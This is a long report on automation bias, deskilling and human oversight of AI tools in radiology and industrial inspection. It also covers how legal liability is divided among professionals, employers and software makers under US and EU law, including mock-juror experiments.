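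The study was observational. It compared two periods, with no comparison group of doctors working without AI during the same months, and patients, schedules or staffing may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Even if it did, the doctors might not have lost any skill. They might have searched less carefully because they had got used to having software check the screen too. Practice, which would help with lost skill, would not necessarily correct this.

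Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
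| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's detection rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a later rate anywhere between about 23% (a fall) and about 31% (a rise), so a 6-point fall like Budzyń's looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one remains possible. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. This study also lacked a comparison group that never used AI, and the doctors may have had too little exposure to AI for their habits to change. An editorial on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, likewise describes its results as reassuring.

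Loss of skill is therefore a plausible but not firmly established risk with this kind of tool. The risk may differ for people who learn the job with AI from the start. In *From resistance to reliance* (2026), by Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 7 of 18 radiologists interviewed were worried about dependence on AI, mostly as a future problem. One compared training with AI to learning to drive only in automatic cars. Another radiologist expected instead that trying to catch the system's mistakes would make them more alert.

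### When deferring is the better choice

Deference, treated so far as a failure, may be the rational choice if the tool is more accurate than the professional. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out the case for what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that people who have an AI system that is reliably better than they are should replace their own reasons with its output, rather than weigh the two against each other. The "track-record" argument for this view is that mixing a better judgment with a worse one tends to lower accuracy.

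Suppose a tool classifies 95% of scans correctly and a radiologist 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 scans:

- Both are right on 855.
- Only the tool is right on 95.
- Only the radiologist is right on 45.
- Both are wrong on 5.

If she always defers, she gets 950 right. If she always follows her own judgment, she gets 900 right, and some of the 50 extra errors could be missed cancers. In that case, patients would die because she valued independence for its own sake. If she settled each of the 140 disagreements by tossing a coin, she would get about 925 right.

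To do better than the tool alone, she must settle more than 95 of the 140 disagreements correctly, which is 68%. If she settles 80% correctly, she gets 967 right. So although she is less accurate than the tool overall, her judgment can improve on its results if she can tell which disagreements are the tool's mistakes. She may be able to when she has information that the tool wasn't given, such as that the patient has had surgery. The experiments suggest that professionals often can't tell when the only clue is in the image and the wrong answer looks plausible.

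Lange rejects preemptionism. An AI system may not have considered everything the user knows, and its record can make it seem infallible. A doctor who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained output also ends up with no understanding of the diagnosis. Lange proposes that people should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

- the question is outside what the system was validated for
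- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- they have evidence that the system probably did not consider

He thinks few current systems are reliable and open enough to deserve this default, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close. He also expects his approach to protect expertise, because people must stay involved enough to spot the exceptions. This seems optimistic, because a radiologist who defers on 98 scans out of 100 gets little practice at recognising the other two, and has to examine all 100 carefully to find them.

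In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that human oversight of medical AI requires competence and "epistemic independence", not just a person's presence. The example above supports valuing independence as a way to catch errors, but not for its own sake. If the radiologist always agrees with the tool, she catches none of its 50 errors, and a hospital that describes her as a safeguard is mistaking her agreement for a second judgment.

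Rational deference also changes what the professional is responsible for. If she had good evidence for deferring, she doesn't deserve blame for the tool's error, like a pilot who trusts a mechanic. She did not judge the output on the scan the tool got wrong, so she has to answer only for her decision to rely on the tool. If the hospital told her to defer, the hospital must answer for that decision too.

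### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that someone overseeing an AI system can reduce its risks only if they have:

- **causal power**, the ability to change the system or its effects
- **epistemic access**, enough knowledge of the situation, including what action would help
- **self-control**, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive
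- **fitting intentions**, the wish to do the job properly

Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with the right intentions. Their account adds attention as a condition alongside control and knowledge. They give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. That person has a working stop button and wants to use it properly, but the oversight is still ineffective. The inspector searching 9,415 unflagged records for 10 defects is in a similar position.

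But equating the four conditions with moral responsibility is too simple. An inspector who slept through her training fails the second condition, but her ignorance doesn't excuse her. The conditions are more useful for checking whether oversight works at a given moment. If one is missing, investigators still have to find out whose fault that was, and sometimes it will be the professional's.

### Whether accountability makes people more careful

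One argument for holding professionals responsible is that it makes them check the tool's output. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that users who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias. In the best-known experiment on this, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used students and a simulated flight. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission.

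Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because they already expected to answer for their flying and the researchers' instructions added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

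Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability could backfire. If a radiologist must write a report whenever she overrides the software, but not when she agrees with it, she has a reason to agree. An employer who wants careful judgment should therefore ask for explanations of both overrides and agreements, or at least of a random sample of each. Accountability mainly affects intentions and effort, so it cannot give someone more time or reveal a defect the scanner did not record.

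### What helps people to check

The most direct remedy for both kinds of error is to read the evidence before seeing the tool's output. If a radiologist finishes her own search before seeing the software's marks, an absence of marks can't lead her to cut it short, though she might hurry if she expects the software to catch her mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

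Professionals who judge a case first can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answers. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say the AI had shown them something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, trust was the main reason they gave. A hospital can limit this deference by saving the first reading and asking for a reason when the final one differs. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends reading first and writing one line about each disagreement. After a year, these notes would show where the tool fails in that department.

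Reading first improves epistemic access but gives up most of the time the tool could save. All 18 radiologists in Chupetlovska's interviews said saving time mattered, and two would reject even a very accurate program if it slowed them down a lot. Reading first is impossible when the software withholds records.

Publishing the tool's error rate is easier, but does little by itself. Skitka's students thought their aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underestimated it and still missed events that it missed. More specific warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which people used a biased AI to classify tissue samples for invented diseases, and concludes that warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias. A weld inspector would probably gain more from knowing which kinds of crack the software tends to miss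 than from knowing its overall miss rate, because she could then look for those cracks.

According to the research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of individual outputs can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task. Checking was relatively easy for the Siemens workers, who could look at the component in question. But an explanation can't help with a defect that the software didn't mark, because there is no mark to explain.

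Test cases with known answers are a better way to address defects that the tool doesn't mark. In the weld example, an inspector who spends ten seconds on each unflagged record comes across a real defect about once every two and a half hours, and may go for days without noticing one. If her employer adds one test defect to every 100 records, she comes across one about every 17 minutes. Frequent defects may keep her searching, as frequent cancers seemed to do for the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study, though they may also lead her to raise more false alarms. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen a system's errors in training are better at detecting them later. Whether the test cases are meant to keep her searching or to train her to detect errors, some must be defects that the tool doesn't mark, because otherwise they test only how well she responds to marks.

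The tool itself also needs testing, because a radiologist who is used to good results may not notice that an update to the software or the scanner has made them worse. Paola Clauser, in an editorial that Hall quotes, recommends that each hospital regularly evaluate its AI on images representative of its own patients.

Limiting workload affects three of Sterz's conditions. Tired people find it harder to stay attentive, hurried people learn less about each case, and someone with only a few seconds may be unable to intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. So besides allowing more time, employers can make overriding the tool as quick as accepting its output. Extra time doesn't guarantee attention, however. Rosbach's pathologists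 gave up correct judgments about as often without a time limit as with one.

Only the employer can put most of these remedies in place. An inspector can study each record before turning on the marks, but she can't add hidden test cases to her own queue or double the hours for a batch. Suppose her employer tests its inspectors and finds that they catch 70% of unmarked defects without the software and 40% with it. If the employer changes nothing and still relies on them to catch what the software misses, it has knowingly accepted most of those misses. It then can't fairly blame the next one on an inspector's carelessness without evidence that she did worse than the tests predicted.

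## Legal liability when a professional used a tool

Courts usually hold liable whoever was careless or sold a defective product, and that may not be the person who made the last decision. For example, an employer may have to explain an accident and pay for it if it already knew that its inspectors missed most defects the tool didn't mark. Several parties can be liable for the same harm, and the rules vary between countries and US states.

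### Who can be liable, and on what test

A professional is liable for negligence if she owed the injured person a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent member of her profession, and thereby caused the injury. A wrong result alone isn't enough to make her liable. A radiologist who misses a cancer that most competent radiologists would also have missed has not been negligent, whether or not she used software.

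*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) reports that most legal experts treat AI that assists a doctor as a tool, and hold the doctor responsible for using or disregarding its advice appropriately. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that healthcare providers remain the liable party in most US states. But "provider" can mean a hospital as well as a doctor, and Anderson also says that the responsible party right now is "the health system".

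The standard of care can change as tools improve. Iong notes that once an accurate tool becomes normal in a field, a doctor could be negligent for not using it. Doctors may then feel pressure to follow the tool against their own judgment, because they expect a court to compare their decision with the tool's output.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if its managers did nothing wrong. This requires a negligent employee. An inspector who carefully read every record her employer's procedure gave her was not negligent, so a worker hurt by a defect documented in a record withheld from her would have to show that the company itself was careless, for example in choosing the tool, the threshold or the schedule.

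American courts sometimes judge such choices by a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. In the example of 10,000 weld records, moving from the middle threshold to the low one flags 7 more defects and adds 33 hours of checking. At $100 an hour, that is about $470 per defect. Suppose one such defect in 1,000 causes an accident costing $2 million. Each defect then carries an expected loss of $2,000, and keeping the middle threshold looks careless. If only one in 10,000 does, the expected loss is $200 and the choice looks reasonable. Courts seldom have figures this neat, but an employer that never estimated them will find its choice harder to defend.

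The injured person must also prove causation, usually by showing that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the American scans that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, radiologists had caught 63% of the cancers that the higher cut-off would have withheld. If no radiologist had read her scan, a woman with one of those cancers could argue that a radiologist would probably have found it. In Norway, screening had detected few of the cancers to which software gave its lowest score, so the same argument would probably fail there. A court would also want an expert to look at the woman's own scan, and she would still have to show that earlier treatment would have helped her.

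American law holds manufacturers liable for three kinds of product defect: a unit that differs from its intended design, a design that is unreasonably dangerous, and inadequate instructions or warnings. One missed cancer does not prove any of these. If a maker accurately states that its tool finds 90% of cancers, some misses are expected. A patient would have a better case if the maker had never tested the tool on the scanners her hospital uses, and it found only 70% of cancers on them.

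American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Aldhafeeri, 2025) reviewed 38 papers and found that liability remains unresolved when radiologists rely on FDA-cleared tools that miss abnormalities. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says, however, that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The plaintiffs in the TruDi lawsuits are trying to hold a maker liable in this way.

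### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Manufacturers normally have to warn people about a product's dangers. For prescription drugs and medical devices, most US states follow the learned intermediary rule, which lets a manufacturer meet this duty by warning the physician, who understands the warning, knows the patient and can decide what to do. If a manufacturer tells radiologists that its software often misses cancers in dense breast tissue, a patient generally cannot sue the manufacturer for failing to tell her too. She may have a claim against a radiologist who disregarded the warning.

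The rule therefore tends to keep liability with the professional, but only if the maker's warning was adequate, and it doesn't excuse a defective design. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a maker should warn health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If the maker warns that the software fails to mark some cancers, a radiologist can search the scans more carefully. She can't do this for scans the software has removed from her list, so a warning about those needs to reach whoever decides how the hospital uses the software.

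The Washington Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), which concerned a prostate operation with the da Vinci robot. Intuitive argued that warning the surgeon was enough, but the court held that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, since the hospital decides which surgeons may use it.

### One cancer, four outcomes

Suppose a woman's breast scan shows a cancer. The software either marks it or does not, and the radiologist either agrees or disagrees with the software.

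| Software | Radiologist | Result | Possible defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: marks the cancer | Follows it and recalls the woman | Cancer found | None |
| Right: marks the cancer | Ignores it and reports a clear scan | Cancer missed | Radiologist, hospital |
| Wrong: leaves it unmarked | Follows it and reports a clear scan | Cancer missed | Radiologist, hospital, maker |
| Wrong: leaves it unmarked | Ignores it and recalls the woman | Cancer found | None |

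If the radiologist dismissed a correct mark, the saved mark is strong evidence against her, because it shows that she had a reason to look at the right place. She may still have a defence if most marks are false and she examined this one and had a sound reason to reject it, since another competent radiologist might have done the same. The maker is unlikely to be liable unless the software produced so many false marks that nobody could use it properly. The hospital may be liable for her negligence, or for its own if it gave her only seconds to check each mark.

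A radiologist cannot defend herself merely by pointing out that the software left the cancer unmarked, since her job was to read the whole scan. The patient would need an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen the cancer. But a competent radiologist working with the software may miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked than one working without it, as the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment did. A radiologist who missed one would therefore look worse than most colleagues reading unaided, but normal compared with colleagues using the same software.

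A court that chose the second comparison would let a common effect of the tool lower the standard of care. If it chose the first, it might hold a radiologist liable for an error that her hospital made more likely. The hospital's liability matters most in that case, particularly if it knew about the effect and did nothing.

Records can also push radiologists towards agreeing with the software. A mark that a radiologist dismisses stays in the file, where a lawyer can find it years later. But if she reports an unmarked scan as clear, the file doesn't show whether she searched it carefully or relied on the absence of marks.

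### The Alabama heart-screening case

In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, 29, had his heart checked at Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December. The clinic used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff performed the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into software that classed each result as normal or abnormal. The report classed the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner at the clinic told him he was healthy. He died that October of an arrhythmia caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

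His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The Alabama Supreme Court's decision of 26 May 2023 (full text in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*) describes software that applied preset medical protocols, not a model that learned from data. The program was a narrow tool, but the case is weak evidence of how courts will treat modern AI.

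Bettelheim writes that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Clause 2.4 stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court used the agreement to determine how tasks were divided between HeartWise and the doctors. HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report, while the doctors had to interpret the results, make a diagnosis and decide whether to refer Sampson to a specialist.

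The court also gave other reasons. It accepted that entering data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols would have been HeartWise's mistakes, but Alicia Sampson had alleged neither and had no evidence of either. Her complaint also did not allege that HeartWise designed the program negligently. The negligence she did allege concerned medical care, which comes under a state malpractice law that both sides agreed did not cover HeartWise. A developer therefore cannot assume that a clause like 2.4 would defeat a well-supported claim that its software was faulty.

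Her own expert also weakened the negligence claim against HeartWise. Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist, testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it. He said he was criticising the clinic, not HeartWise.

HeartWise still faced part of the lawsuit because the court revived a claim that its website had misled Joshua Sampson about what the program could do. His mother had testified that the family looked at the site together before booking. One justice disagreed, noting that Sampson had named only his sister on the clinic's form as the person who told him about the program. The court did not decide whether the website's statements were false. It rejected the equivalent claim against the clinic because Sampson had seen the clinic's sign and brochures only after arriving for his appointment.

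The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, because the trial court had dismissed them although the defendants had never asked it to. The Supreme Court sent the claims back without deciding whether anyone had been negligent, so the case did not establish that the doctors were liable either.

One of the doctors, Jeffrey Saylor, testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. A technician had taken measurements from the scan, and Saylor believed that only those numbers went to HeartWise, so "normal" described the numbers and not the images. The clinic had the film and, as Clause 2.4 confirmed, the authority to act on it, so its doctors were in a different position from an inspector whose employer gives her only flagged records.

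### What inspectors and engineers put their names to

A doctor clearly owes her patient a duty of care, but a weld inspector may never meet the worker who stands beside the pipe. The worker must therefore first show that the inspector or her company owed him a duty. *Lance v. Ramanauskas*, an Alabama case that Alicia Sampson relied on, would help him. A motel vending machine electrocuted a child, and the parents sued the distributor. The court applied the principle that a company that takes on a contractual duty also owes it to anyone else a breach could foreseeably injure. An inspection company can easily foresee that steam from a missed crack in a pipe may scald someone.

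The worker may mainly have to sue the inspection company and the software maker, because in most US states he usually can't sue his own employer for negligence. In exchange, workers' compensation gives him limited benefits from his employer without proof of fault. For industrial products, many states sometimes let a maker rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass on warnings. This is a looser counterpart to the learned intermediary rule, which doesn't apply to weld inspection.

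An inspector who signs a report attests that she carried out the inspection it describes and that the findings are hers, but she does not guarantee that the weld is sound. The wording of the report therefore affects liability. Alabama's fraud statute, quoted in *Sampson*, covers false statements made by mistake if another person acts on them. If a company reports a full inspection of 10,000 welds when a person read only 585 records, a plant owner who relied on the report might have a claim for misrepresentation even without proof that the inspector read those records carelessly.

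An engineer's seal implies responsible charge, meaning direct control of the work while it was under way. North Carolina expects the engineer to prove this control, whereas in a negligence case the injured person has to prove carelessness. A licensing board can also discipline an engineer even when nobody has been hurt.

The NSPE ethics board does not award compensation, but a lawyer could use its opinions, such as its ruling against sealing AI-drafted plans after a cursory review, as evidence of what the profession expects. Responsible charge holds the professional responsible more firmly than negligence does, since checking the finished work is not enough to meet the standard. It can also divide responsibility among several professionals who certify separate parts of a job. For example, an engineer could certify the validation of inspection software, and the inspector could sign only for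 the records she read.

### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

Some American rules treat a clinician's judgment as a safeguard. In December 2016, Congress excluded certain decision software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. In the current version of the guidance, dated 29 January 2026, FDA (2026) sets out the four conditions that software must meet:

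- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

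The first condition excludes software that analyses images, including every tool that marks or sorts scans, so the FDA still regulates these tools as devices. Software that proposes a summary from a radiologist's written findings can be exempt.

To satisfy the fourth condition, FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they developed it on and how it performed in clinical studies. FDA also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information. FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may qualify, but software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours does not.

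FDA made two notable changes to its guidance in January 2026. It had previously allowed only software that lists options, as Hooper Lundy notes, but will now also tolerate software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. It also moved its restriction on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the second change makes little practical difference and adds that FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not legally binding.

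The exemption depends on what the maker intends the professional to be able to do, not on what professionals actually do. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, including the failure to act when software gives no prompt, but mainly treats it as a problem of urgency and the degree of automation. Rosbach's pathologists showed this bias even without time pressure. If clinicians behave similarly with exempt software, it is possible that neither they nor the regulator has checked it properly.

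These rules determine which software FDA regulates, and leave liability to the courts. But the exemption can increase the clinician's exposure to liability, because the software's maker can argue that it gave her all the information she needed to judge the recommendation. A clinician who had two minutes per patient could reply that she had no time to use that information.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

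The EU's AI Act relies on the professional but also places duties on makers and employers. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that leaves an inspector no time to disagree with the software would have trouble showing that it had given her the necessary support.

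These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of uses that includes critical infrastructure. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a scan-reading tool in 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying, although separate provisions cover systems meant for public authorities.

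Industrial inspection is harder to classify. Software that looks for cracks in a steam pipe is not a medical device, and it may or may not count as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The 2026 regulation also moved AI in machinery out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the rules for machinery.

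The AI Act does not entitle an injured patient or worker to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims against developers easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. National law still governs claims that a doctor or an inspector was careless.

### The EU's new product liability rules

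Injured people will have a stronger claim against makers under Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It covers software however a company supplies it, including over the internet, and treats AI providers as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

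The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update may bring one under the new rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted a national law to implement the directive, and ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline. The directive does not bind the UK, but the UK's Law Commission proposed in October 2026 extending British product liability law to software and AI.

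A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a maker accurately states that its crack detector misses 10 cracks in 1,000, the detector may not be defective even when one of those misses hurts somebody. A detector sold for use on thin pipes is probably defective if it misses 300 in 1,000 on them. The worker would have little chance of discovering that figure alone, because the test results belong to the maker. Under the directive, he can ask a court to order their disclosure once he has shown that his claim is plausible. If the maker refuses to comply, the court can presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

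Makers that can still update their software also cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from their own update or their failure to supply a necessary safety update. Hospitals and inspection companies can take on a maker's liability too. Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now?* explains that a business may count as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. A company that retrained a crack detector on its own welds could fall under this rule, but one that only chose among the maker's thresholds probably would not.

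The directive does not change the professional's own liability, because it covers products, not services such as reading a scan. It also does not help a plant owner whose business loses money while a pipe is out of use, because only individuals can claim.

Article 13 prevents a maker from reducing what it owes an injured person because someone else also contributed to the harm. If a defective detector fails to mark a crack and a careless inspector also misses it, a worker injured as a result can claim full compensation from the maker. The maker may then try to recover part of it from the inspection company under national law.

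## How blame is assigned, and proposals to share it

When an American malpractice case goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was careless. Liability therefore depends partly on what ordinary people think a doctor should have done with a tool's output. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that blame depends on more than what the doctor could have done differently.

### What mock jurors blame a radiologist for

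Michael Bernstein, who also led the study of unread breast scans, published an experiment with Grayson Baird and other colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist in an imaginary lawsuit. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who said no, and so sided with the patient.

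| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Although the radiologist made the same mistake in every version, participants were harsher when the AI had found the abnormality, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 or 14 for the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, they blamed the radiologist about as much as when there was no AI. Some extra blame for dismissing an alarm is defensible, because the alarm gave the radiologist a reason to look again.

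The effect of the error rates is harder to justify. Participants who learned that half the AI's alarms were false no longer blamed the radiologist significantly more for the missed bleed than participants who read about no AI. But a scan with an alarm still had an even chance of showing a bleed, and so deserved a very careful look. If 1 scan in 100 contains a bleed, a scan with an alarm is 50 times as likely as an average scan to contain one. Some participants may instead have thought that the tool was no better than tossing a coin.

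The 1% figure can also mislead people in another way. If 1 scan in 100 has a bleed, a useless tool that called every scan clear would be wrong on only 1% of its clear results. A defence lawyer could truthfully quote that number, and jurors might conclude that a bleed missed by such a good tool must have been very hard to see. They would also need to know the tool's sensitivity.

Error rates made less difference in the cancer story, where they lowered blame by 6 or 7 points. Each group had about 136 people, so chance could easily explain differences of that size. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that AI makes mistakes.

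### Reading the scan twice

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the researchers kept the AI's answer the same and varied what the radiologist did. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the story that 282 people read. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors then give the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

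In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient.

The radiologist who read twice had two chances to find the bleed and the same warning before making the final decision. If blame depended only on control, that radiologist would deserve at least as much as the one who read once. Participants may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care, which is reasonable to consider when judging negligence. Or they may have respected a radiologist who had formed an independent opinion first. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group read about a radiologist who looked twice with the AI's result on the screen both times.

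Radiologists often don't choose how many times they read a scan. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice must weigh the extra reading time against the lower risk of liability. But if a hospital saves time by allowing only one reading, a radiologist who is sued faces a less sympathetic jury because of the hospital's choice.

These attitudes also give doctors a reason to agree with the software. Baird, quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, says the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree, and patients then go through unnecessary tests. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment on treatment decisions with 2,000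 US adults. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

These percentages do not predict how often patients win in court. Real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before they decide. They must also consider whether the mistake caused the injury. The random assignment gives good evidence that the details changed people's opinions, but those details might matter much less in a two-week trial, or much more if a lawyer keeps repeating them.

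The participants in Bernstein and Baird's experiments also could judge only the radiologist. They might have blamed the radiologist less if they could have blamed the hospital or the software's maker too. According to Penn State, the researchers used imaginary cases because most malpractice claims end in private settlements and the rest take years. Lawyers settle partly based on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can affect cases that never go to trial.

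### Crumple zones and liability sinks

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, while the nearest human operator takes the blame, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. This can be accidental or intentional.

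One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, then stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but other people had designed the automation and the training that left them unprepared.

A moral crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap, because people who want someone to blame may settle on the operator when nobody deserves blame. It can also protect a designer or manager who does deserve it. But an operator who gets the blame may deserve it too. An inspector is in a crumple zone if she is blamed for missing a crack in a record that software withheld from her, but not if she had plenty of time and dismissed a flag without opening the record.

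Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about the law in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warning that clinicians could unfairly absorb legal liability for errors over which they have limited control. If a clinician approves each recommendation, the maker can argue that a human, not the software, made the decision, even if clinicians rarely catch the software's mistakes.

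So far this is more a warning than an established pattern. The court in the Alabama heart-screening case did not decide whether the doctors were negligent, and the patients in the TruDi cases sued the company. Private settlements also make it hard to count how often clinicians pay for a tool's errors.

Employers usually pay for their doctors' negligence, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that legal blame still matters because a lawsuit can damage a doctor's career and personal life. It also argues that software companies that face no liability have no incentive to make their systems work better than profit requires. Companies have knowingly sold faulty products when paying claims was cheaper than fixing them, and the paper cites an example from the car industry.

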